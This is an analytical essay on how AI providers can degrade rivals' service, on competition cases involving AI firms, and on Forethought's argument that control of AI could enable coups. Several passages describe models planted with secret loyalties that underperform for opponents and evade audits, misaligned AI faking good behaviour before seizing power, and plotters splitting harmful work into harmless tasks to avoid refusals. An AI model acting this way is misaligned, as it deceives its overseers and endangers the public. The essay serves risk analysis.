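A provider can disadvantage a rival without changing the price. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, list several ways, such as answering the rival's requests more slowly, limiting its inputs to a shorter length or holding back new features. If each request takes half a second longer, a person chatting with the model may not notice, but a coding agent that makes 60 requests in a row finishes 30 seconds later.

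Outsiders can't see whose requests a provider handles first. If a customer complains, the provider can blame a shortage of chips, a safety check or a measure against abuse, and any of these may be true. The provider's own product may also be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani add that a provider may prefer to keep rivals "living but not thriving", because they still pay for access and make its platform more attractive.

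One proposed test is to send similar requests through the provider's own application and through its API, under similar conditions. An auditor would investigate if the slowest response times, or the share of requests rejected, differed by more than about 15% for a week without a documented reason. This requires no access to the model's weights. But the provider's own application may add a system prompt or reuse stored results, so the two routes are never quite the same, and a lasting difference would not reveal the provider's motive.

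Events at Anthropic in spring 2026 show that a shortage of computing capacity can be a plausible explanation for worse service. Gergely reports complaints that the company had quietly made Claude Code worse, and some customers on a $20-a-month plan lost the tool days after subscribing. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about 80-fold. When it rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX in May, it doubled some of Claude Code's usage limits. The timing suggests that the shortage was real, and Anthropic was hardly favouring its own product. However, a company without enough chips still has to decide which customers get worse service, and it could use a real shortage as an excuse for choosing a rival.

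### When degrading a rival pays

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a companion paper to that essay, works out when a provider would profit from giving its rivals worse service. In the paper's economic model, a single provider has its own application and competes with several identical rivals that build applications on its AI model. Each consumer chooses an application. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, how much effort to put into their products and what to charge.

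Let q₀ be the quality of service that the provider gives its own application and q₁ the quality it gives each rival. The other quantities are:

- α, the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI service
- m, the provider's profit margin on its own application
- s₀ and s₁, the market shares of the provider's application and of each rival
- p, the fee each rival pays for access
- ρ, the probability that a rival enters or stays
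- η, the percentage change in ρ when q₁ changes by 1%
- γ, which sets how quickly the cost of better service rises

The provider improves its own service until the extra profit from doing so equals the extra cost:

α m s₀(1 − s₀) = γq₀

Better service for a rival has two effects on the provider's income. It makes the rival likelier to stay and pay the fee, but it also draws customers away from the provider's application. The provider therefore stops where

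pρη/q₁ − α m s₀s₁ = γq₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap between q₀ and q₁. Rivals get worse service than the provider's own application if

α m s₀(1 − s₀ + s₁) > pρη/q₁

The left side is what the provider gains in its own market by favouring itself, and the right side is what it loses in fees.

Suppose α is 0.8, m and γ are both 1, the provider's application has half the market and each rival has a tenth. Let the fee be 0.056, and let ρ and η both be 0.5, so that pρη is 0.014. The first equation gives

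q₀ = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

and the second holds when q₁ is 0.1, because 0.014/0.1 − 0.04 = 0.1. The condition is satisfied, since 0.24 is greater than 0.14, and rivals get half the quality that the provider gives itself.

Only 0.018 of the gap of 0.1 is sabotage, meaning that it comes from the provider's wish to hold rivals back. If the provider had no application of its own to protect, the term for lost customers would disappear and q₁ would be about 0.118. The rest of the gap arises because the provider earns more from improving its own product than from improving its rivals'. An audit that found a gap of 0.1 could not separate the two causes.

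If the access fee rose from 0.056 to 0.192 and nothing else changed, both sides of the condition would equal 0.24 and the gap would vanish, because the provider would lose too much by driving rivals away. A regulator that forced the fee down might therefore cause rivals to get slower service.

Besanson draws six predictions from the model and its extensions:

1. Providers with more products of their own will show larger gaps in service.
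2. AI assistants will steer users towards the provider's own tools more often where outsiders can't observe the choice.
3. Gaps will widen once customers are locked in.
4. The harm will be greatest in applications that depend most on the AI service.
5. Where a provider restricts its best model, customers will divide into two groups with clearly different capabilities.
6. Those differences in capability will last longer than differences in speed.

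The third prediction comes from a version with two periods. In the first, the provider treats rivals well so that they build their products around its model. In the second, it worsens the service until they are barely better off staying than leaving. If a rival could earn $10 million a year with another supplier but switching would cost $3 million, the provider can cut the rival's profit to about $7 million before the rival leaves.

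Nobody had systematically measured these gaps when Besanson wrote in April 2026. His estimates of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI don't follow from his own formula. With the inputs he lists for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1), q₀ can't exceed 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08, and the gap can't be larger than q₀. The incentive he describes is still plausible, but his ranking of companies deserves little weight.

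The model also assumes a single dominant provider, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to businesses, and some customers use software that can send each request to any of them. One supplier can do little harm to a rival that can switch easily. Besanson argues that the model still applies where a firm has built its product around one provider's features. He also points out that Microsoft could steer users of its office software towards OpenAI's models but added Claude as an option, which he thinks was probably because of competition and regulators' attention.

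### Coding tools that lost access to Claude

In early June 2025 Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay (Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025)). It bought some capacity from other suppliers and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It also removed direct access to the three models for its free users, who could still use Claude by paying Anthropic themselves.

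Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude just after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of compute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

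The evidence fits Kaplan's explanation better than the possibility that Windsurf lost access because it competed with Claude Code. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's tool Devin also compete with Claude Code, but they seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, when Windsurf did not (The American Bazaar (2025)). A shortage alone would not explain why Windsurf lost access while these competitors kept theirs. After the OpenAI deal fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

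Windsurf still belonged to its founders and investors in June, so Anthropic was not yet supplying its main rival, which few people would expect a company to do. Windsurf's users had also done nothing to Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic also cut off developers at xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. Gergely thinks Anthropic probably wanted to stop xAI from training Grok on Claude's answers.

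### What the FTC found in cloud partnerships

AI developers can also be the customers in this relationship, because they rent computers from companies that sell competing models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, makes no finding that anyone broke the law.

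The staff's first concern was access to compute. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The staff also worried that developers would find it hard to leave a cloud provider. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Moving also takes time. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so.

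The third concern was cloud companies' access to information about other developers' models. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one tracked how often its customers chose its own models over other companies' models and used the figures in business decisions. A cloud company that resells many developers' models can collect such figures on all of them, including those it has no partnership with.

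The documents date from September 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since found other suppliers of compute. The largest developers now seem less dependent on one cloud company than the FTC's staff feared, but a start-up has much less bargaining power.

### Competition cases in 2026

Some of the newest cases concern access to users. On 15 January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp, which left only its own assistant, Meta AI. In February the European Commission set out its objections, saying that Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging and that WhatsApp was an important way for assistants to reach people (Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions*, 2026). Meta replied that people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and elsewhere (AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*). This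 argument is good when applied to ChatGPT but weaker when applied to a small start-up that few people have heard of.

Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission judged too high for them to afford. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026)). The order doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law.

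In January, the Commission also opened six-month proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI companies the same access to features as its own services. Google said that Android, its phone software, is already open, and that more rules could harm privacy and security (Associated Press' *EU steps in to make sure Google gives rivals access* (2026)).

Regulators in Britain and the United States are examining how Microsoft combines AI with software that offices already use. On 16 October Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving the company "strategic market status" in business software. The CMA plans to assess whether other AI tools can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The status would allow special rules but would not be a finding of wrongdoing (Market Business News' *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).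 Microsoft says its products work alongside competing services, and a final decision is due by February 2027 (The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*).

The FTC opened its own investigation of Microsoft in 2024. By February 2026 it had demanded information from at least six competitors, partly about how Microsoft bundles AI with Windows and Office. Microsoft has said that technical differences cause some of the difficulty of using its products with other companies' services, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. In July the FTC was still investigating whether Microsoft's licensing terms and built-in AI lock customers in (Kim, 2026, *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*).

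Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, for almost $13 billion could also affect customers' main alternative to hosted models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal would tie the platform's users to Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other hardware. Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, normally too little for the EU to review the purchase. An EU court should rule in December 2026 on whether the Commission could review Nvidia's purchase of another small company, Run:ai.

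After a 15-month inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the CMA concluded in March 2025 that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership (Macfarlanes' *Open And Shut?* (2025)).

### When dependence becomes a safety problem

A customer that tolerates a slow coding tool because switching providers is expensive may also tolerate more serious misuse, such as a provider reading confidential files or slanting its model's answers. If switching would cost a firm $3 million, the firm has a financial reason to stay as long as the misuse costs it less than that.

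Losing customers deters a provider from misuse only if the expected loss is larger than the gain. Let V be the value of its business, d the chance that customers discover the misuse, and f the share of business that would then leave. The expected loss is

d × f × V

Suppose a provider's business is worth $1 billion, and misuse would bring in $10 million but has a 20% chance of being discovered. If discovery would drive away 30% of the business, the expected loss is $60 million and the misuse is unprofitable. If customers are so dependent that only 2% of the business would leave, the expected loss is $4 million and the misuse is profitable, unless fines or lawsuits make up the difference.

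Customers' freedom to leave matters much less when misuse is well hidden. If misuse has a 1% chance of being discovered, the provider's expected loss is only $3 million, even if 30% of customers would leave on discovering it. Competition can discourage a provider from openly weakening its privacy terms, but it gives little protection against a well-hidden backdoor.

In 2025 the CMA found that technical and commercial barriers lock British cloud customers into their first choice of provider, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA told to expedite action against AWS and Microsoft* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft have since dropped their data transfer fees for customers who switch, but the CMA wants them to do more. It also warns governments and critical organisations against relying too heavily on one technology company. A ministry that runs its daily work on a provider's model would find it hard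 to punish that provider by cancelling the contract.

A dominant provider may also face fewer critics. A firm that tests AI systems for safety might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the provider if its own products depend on the provider's model. An engineer who reports misuse risks losing both the job and the chance of similar work elsewhere, because few other employers remain. The FTC's staff noted that it is hard to learn to build the largest models outside a few companies, and that in 2024 the heads of three AI start-ups moved to Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

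More competition could make some dangers worse. A company afraid of losing customers may shorten its safety tests, while a dominant one can delay a release with less risk of losing them. A duty to supply everyone would also weaken a provider's power to refuse service, which has good uses. Microsoft, for example, cut off an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance.

Besanson suggests three conditions for treating a restriction on a powerful model as a real safety measure. The provider should publish its reasons, give access to competitors who have the same legitimate need as other approved users, and say what would have to change before it released the model more widely. He judges that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview met all three in April 2026, when the approved organisations included Google and Microsoft. A provider that met these conditions could still welcome the commercial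 advantage, but it could not use safety as a pretext for shutting out only its rivals.

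## How control of AI could become political power

An engineer who steals weights, or a company that shuts out a rival, still has to answer to courts and police. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that control of AI could let a small group take over the state that runs those courts. Their report, which Forethought published in April 2025, is about AI-enabled coups, meaning illegitimate seizures of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The argument has five steps:

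1. Nobody rules alone. A dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and a plotter needs some of these people to help and the rest to stand aside.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, including the fighting.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person, openly or secretly.
4. A few people may have much more capable AI than everybody else.
5. A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize a state, including an established democracy.

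The conclusion doesn't always depend on both step 3 and step 4. If robot soldiers obeyed only the president, the president could seize power with AI that was no better than anyone else's.

There is good historical support for the claim that seizing power requires other people's cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers take power, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on the office, as happened in Venezuela. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, which he attributes to soldiers' loyalty to the law and their expectation that other soldiers share it. Coup leaders also need cooperation after they take power. In one case in Ghana, discontent with a military government was so widespread that the officers gave way to a more democratic one.

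### How the risk factors reinforce one another

Forethought identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI. Open loyalty could come about through ordinary management decisions. In one of the report's examples, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers object that these would slow the work. Putting a secret loyalty into the next model may not be illegal, in which case the system would do it if asked.

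Each risk factor can help produce the others. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey every order can have them build models that are secretly loyal to the executive, and no human engineer has to know. A president with exclusive access to a superior AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army, and later whether the army has enough of them for a coup to succeed. A secretly loyal model can also create exclusive access by doing its best work for its principal while underperforming for everyone else or misleading the principal's opponents.

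The report combines all three in a fictional story about Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. At his AI adviser's suggestion, he has them make all future models secretly loyal to him. The military then adopts drones and tanks designed by those models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. The plot works only because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to discover what he has done.

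### How many AI workers one project could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI system that matches human experts. One diagram in the report shows only the top of this range, from 1 billion up. The calculation assumes that AI gets as much done per computing operation as the human brain, and it puts the brain at somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Both ends of the range then imply a project with about 10²³ operations per second:

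10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an average American worker, so each copy counts as nearly five workers. The copies together would equal 5 million to 50 billion workers. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do 30 working days' worth of work in a day.

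The computing power looks attainable. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the project would need the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million at the end of 2025. If the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 1.9 billion by the end of 2029, and the project would need about a twentieth of that. OpenAI was using about a tenth of the world's compute in 2025.

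The assumption about efficiency is much less certain. If AI needed 100 times as many operations as a brain to do the same work, the range would fall to between 50,000 and 500 million workers. Forethought also expects the AI workforce to exceed, by orders of magnitude, all the labour the world now puts into military research, cyberattack and strategic planning. That is easy to believe at the top of the original range. At the bottom of that range, 5 million AI workers would equal only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide, though a project could concentrate them on a few military problems. Research also requires experiments, materials and factories, which more copies of a model don't supply.

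### Five routes to a coup

| Route | Likeliest plotter | Does the army need autonomous weapons first? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Head of state or senior commander | Yes |
| Secret loyalties in weapons | Leader of an AI project | Yes |
| Hacking | Anyone far ahead in cyberattack | Yes |
| Privately built force | Someone with exclusive access to AI that designs weapons | No |
| Erosion of democratic checks | Head of state | No |

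Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for obeying the law. If robots replaced the operators and nothing else changed, nobody in the chain of command could refuse an illegal order. A head of state could present this as normal, since drones have never been designed to check whether an order is lawful. Training the robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief would not be enough unless someone also decided which takes priority. Forethought adds that a leader with superior AI could use it to find legal arguments that the robots would accept, including loopholes that human officers wouldn't take seriously.

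Secret loyalties could reach weapons through the AI models used to design them. Defence contractors might all use the leading developer's models to stay competitive, and a compromised model could then hide a loyalty or a backdoor in each design. Testing at the time of purchase might be too late, because AI systems inside the developer could already have put great effort into passing the tests.

Weapons that one company's AI designed in a hurry might share a lot of software and therefore the same flaws, which could let an attacker hack thousands of them at once. The attacker wouldn't need to control them all. In the report's example, a president disables some of the army's robots and uses the rest to impose martial law.

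Plotters could bypass the official army by building a private force. They would have AI design new weapons and automated factories build them, perhaps under cover of a genuine defence project. Cheap robots would make this easier. Forethought cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to under $1. On AXRP, Davidson accepted that this route relies on much bolder claims about what superintelligent AI could do with a small amount of physical equipment.

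The last route is an executive coup aided by AI. A leader could use AI to plan election campaigns, spread targeted disinformation, find gaps in the constitution, and replace officials who might refuse orders, including those at an electoral commission. If officers came to rely on a single AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could also have every copy recommend support for the coup at the same moment.

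It is uncertain how well AI would do at politics. Davidson described a Reddit experiment in which AI-written comments scored near the top 1 percent of human commenters for persuasiveness. The researchers had let the AI pose as people, against the forum's rules, and reportedly abandoned plans to publish the study. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where computers can check answers immediately and so give AI plenty of practice.

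### Power through wealth and influence

Hadshar agrees with Davidson that coups are a serious danger but gives more weight to slower changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she describes three developments that reinforce one another: seizures of power, growing wealth, and damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening. A company that became enormously rich could buy political influence. If it also ran the AI systems that people consult about politics, slightly biased advice from those systems could make resistance less likely.

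AI would make money more useful for gaining power because money could then buy work without anybody's consent. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. Many people refuse to join projects they find abhorrent, and large workforces are hard to coordinate. The owner of a capable model could add workers by running more copies of it, up to the number the available chips could support.

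AI could also change what governments need from their citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compared this to the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have avoided the curse because its institutions were strong before it had oil money, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Or it may have avoided it because it depends less on oil, in which case even strong institutions might not survive an economy where almost all revenue comes from AI companies.

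In the most extreme version, one company or country outgrows everybody else. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output, more than any company has today, and doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (2/1.03)^t

The company would produce half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. Throughout that time it would need land, electricity, materials and customers, and governments could tax it or break it up. 80,000 Hours accepts that these complications make this outcome less likely.

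Hadshar imagines that elections in a country like the United States would continue but matter less and less. In her scenario, parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people keep their votes today although they produce little. This is good evidence that political rights can outlast a person's economic usefulness, but weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works, because today's governments still depend on other people's taxes and labour.

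Hadshar does expect governments to share out some of the wealth. But she worries that people who live on benefits can't strike, so they would depend on the government's continued goodwill. Still, this process would give voters and courts many more chances to respond than a coup would. Her pessimism depends partly on AI changing things so fast, and shaping public opinion so much, that people don't use those chances.

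### Whether one developer has to dominate

Forethought considers the danger significantly higher if there is a single leading AI project, but doesn't assume there will be one. How much a single leading project matters depends on who the plotter is. A president with the legal authority to decide how the army's robots behave doesn't need a monopoly on good AI, because even if opponents had equally good models, they couldn't install them on hardware that the government controls.

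A company would need something close to dominance in military AI to stage a coup. On the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, since they make the fighter planes. Davidson answered that a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and would have to conspire with the other manufacturers. AI could remove the need for soldiers, but it would remove the need for a conspiracy only if one company's models ran most of the military's systems. Otherwise a rival's AI could monitor that company's models, or a rival's weapons could be used to resist.

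The main argument for expecting such dominance is that AI could automate AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at the pace of the time, within four months of full automation. A developer with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2. Forethought also expects rising costs to drive out competitors, and thinks governments may merge projects for security reasons.

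Competition has so far been stronger than this implies. The report itself notes that four groups trained models near the frontier in the two decades to 2020, and more than twenty did so afterwards. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. At the speed Davidson estimates, however, three months would bring more than two years of ordinary progress. Today's small gaps are reassuring only if automated research speeds up progress less than that, or if several developers achieve it at almost the same time.

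### Whether soldiers and courts would stop a coup

If an army had automated only part of its forces, its human soldiers could still resist a coup. Forethought replies that very small forces have carried out coups before. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

Davidson draws his explanation of how coups succeed from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and be on the winning side, so each one's actions depend on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they have won and threaten anybody who might contradict them. If nobody objects, every officer concludes that the rest have accepted the new government, even if most of them privately oppose it. On this view, it could be enough for a tenth of the army's AI systems to be secretly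 loyal to the plotters, provided the rest did nothing in the confusion.

This makes a coup by a minority plausible, but neither Dahomey nor Ghana was a long-established democracy. Soldiers are less likely to believe an announcement of victory where they strongly expect one another to defend the constitution. The plotters would probably have to control communications as well as robots. Whether the remaining AI systems did nothing would also depend on how their designers had told them to behave in a constitutional crisis.

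Courts could declare a leader's orders illegal, but people or machines would have to enforce the ruling. How a court would rule is also uncertain. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one, because the framers never imagined such an army.

Courts can also be slow and divided, as they were over the Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic. The appeals court's reading in that dispute might allow the government to penalise a company that supplied the army with robots trained to disobey unlawful orders, although no court has considered such a case.

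### Whether the AI would refuse or turn on the plotter

AI systems might refuse to take part. Forethought doesn't expect them to be blindly loyal by default, because many people will press for models that follow the law, especially in government. But a developer's leaders could use a helpful-only model or retrain one that refused. A plotter could also divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, and a model given only one task at a time might not refuse. For example, searching for software flaws is normal security work, and drafting a lobbying campaign is legal.

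The risk of misalignment could also discourage a plotter, who would have to trust the AI with weapons. Filan pointed out that if an AI could hide its loyalty to a chief executive from auditors, it could presumably hide its own goals from the chief executive. He doubted that someone with a comfortable life would accept even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI.

Davidson wasn't persuaded, because passing tests it was trained on shows only that a model can pass those tests, and the company might keep better ones that the model had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible earlier than this kind of deception, because a large team can plan a loyalty in detail, while a scheming model would have to work out its strategy alone. A company that had already decided to release a model despite a 5% risk might also see little extra danger in giving it a secret loyalty.

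He agreed with Filan that fear of misalignment would give a plotting company a reason to hold back, since it would have to spread its AI faster than its competitors to control enough of the army. That helps only if the company's leaders take misalignment seriously. If they wrongly believed that the AI was on their side, the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power from them. Forethought's argument therefore doesn't require anybody to have solved alignment.

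The risk of discovery may deter a company more than the risk of disobedience. Somebody could keep a copy of the weights and examine it years later with a better test. If the chance of discovery were 10% each year, the chance over five years would be 41%. The army would also use hundreds of different AI systems rather than identical robot soldiers, so a loyalty hidden in one general-purpose model would have to get past the military's own checks and into enough of those systems. A president can demand loyal systems openly and so faces neither problem.

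### What has come nearer since 2025

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than the models of the time. The largest change since then is in AI research. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. This brings the field closer to the rapid progress that could put one developer far ahead. As AI replaces researchers, there may also be fewer people who would notice a suspicious change to a model. No developer has announced that it has replaced all its researchers, so a chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would probably still have to deceive or recruit some of them.

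There are now also real cases of exclusive access. Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026 both gave a few people knowledge or tools for cyberattacks that others lacked. Gaining political power through hacking would require this kind of advantage, but there is no sign that anybody used either for political ends.

Armies have much further to go, because three of the five routes need fully autonomous weapons in wide use and military purchasing is notoriously slow. When Qureshi raised this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. She also worries about slow adoption, since an army with little experience of checking AI might suddenly buy a lot of it in a crisis. That could happen, but until it does,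 slow purchasing leaves time to decide whose orders autonomous weapons should follow.

Someone already in office is best placed to erode democratic checks, and could do so without robots. Davidson said on AXRP that fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, are at particularly high risk of an executive coup because their leaders already have much of the power they would need.

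## Is concentrated control the largest danger from AI?

A coup by people who control AI is only one of the disasters that researchers fear. A misaligned AI might take power for itself, or a terrorist group might use AI to design a biological weapon. Each danger has people who rank it first, but some rank by how likely a disaster is, and others by how harmful, hard to undo or neglected it is.

### Who ranks concentrated power first or near first

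The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today" in a July 2026 essay, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026). They worry about companies that exploit the public and manipulate politics. A month later, in Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), they proposed reforms that include higher taxes on profits and stronger antitrust enforcement. They accept that these reforms are not specific to AI and respond to problems of capitalism that AI makes worse.

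Misuse by AI providers is plausible, since companies already lobby governments and exploit their customers, but it is less clear why the danger would be existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated control alone is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the providers' influence would become harmful and why the available means of correction would fail.

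*Extinction-level capitalism*, by the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, argues that AI that works as intended will gradually corrode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, by strengthening the existing trend towards concentrated capital. This requires no malicious actor, so fewer things have to go wrong than in a coup. But a gradual change also gives voters more time to respond. Butterick claims only that the risk deserves more attention than it gets.

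*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting and consumer choice may give people less influence as AI replaces human labour and thinking. In this account, people could lose influence without any small group gaining it, so spreading ownership of AI more widely would not necessarily solve the problem.

Davidson calls AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but ranks AI takeover first.

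80,000 Hours draws partly on history to argue that concentrated control could do severe harm. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power may also be worse than average, and would have little reason to consider anyone else's interests once their position was secure. Even a kind ruler might impose one set of values on everyone and never question them, which 80,000 Hours compares to making the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians permanent.

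This danger differs from past tyrannies mainly in its permanence. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. Strikes would achieve little if machines did all the work, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Neglect is a reason to work on a danger, but it doesn't make the danger larger. Suppose coups threatened a tenth as much harm as AI takeover but had a twentieth as many researchers. If the value of one more researcher is proportional to the harm divided by the number of researchers already at work, a new researcher would do twice as much good by studying coups as by studying AI takeover. Davidson could therefore be right about where researchers should go even if AI takeover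 is the greater danger.

### Why others put misaligned AI first

Most human dictators want other people to exist, if only to rule them, but a misaligned AI might not. It could pursue goals that no human wants, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, and it wouldn't have to be conscious to do so.

Developers might also fail to notice in time that a model is misaligned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human oversight breaks down once AI systems can misbehave in ways people can't recognise. A capable system with the wrong goals could fake good behaviour throughout its training and seize power later. There is no widely accepted method of preventing this. Breaking up the largest providers wouldn't solve the problem, because ten smaller ones using the same flawed training methods might all produce misaligned models.

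*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. The classic arguments for expecting an attempt therefore assume that a takeover would be very easy. If people and other AI systems could resist effectively, even an AI with bad goals might do better by cooperating. Rose Hadshar, who later worked with Davidson on coups, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

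Progress on alignment could make concentrated power more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one would give the people who control it unparalleled power, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. The dilemma is most serious if "aligned" only means obedient. A model trained to refuse to help anyone seize power would be less useful for that purpose, although the developer's leaders might be able to remove the refusals through further training.

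### Why others put misuse by outsiders first

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates ranks bioterrorism as his top AI concern, according to GeekWire. In a January 2026 letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. By August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reported. The direction of the change is more informative than the number, which is one person's judgement.

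In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) discusses AI systems with goals of their own, misuse by small groups, and misuse by powerful organisations, including AI-enabled totalitarianism. Of the ways small groups might misuse AI, biology worries him most by far, because he considers it both very destructive and hard to defend against. His company sells closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but Gates shares his concern about biology and has less to gain.

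The argument for ranking biological attacks above concentrated control starts with the number of people who might do harm. A biological attack requires both the wish to kill and the skill to make a weapon, and few people have had both. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could, which is 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If 1% of them have the skill, there are 8 potential attackers. If AI coaching raises that share to 10%, there are 80, even though no more people want to attack. By contrast, only a few executives and heads of state are in a position to attempt a coup with AI.

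An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice as well as knowledge. Society could probably rebuild even after a terrible pandemic, so misuse by outsiders ranks lower for how permanent its damage would be than for how likely it is.

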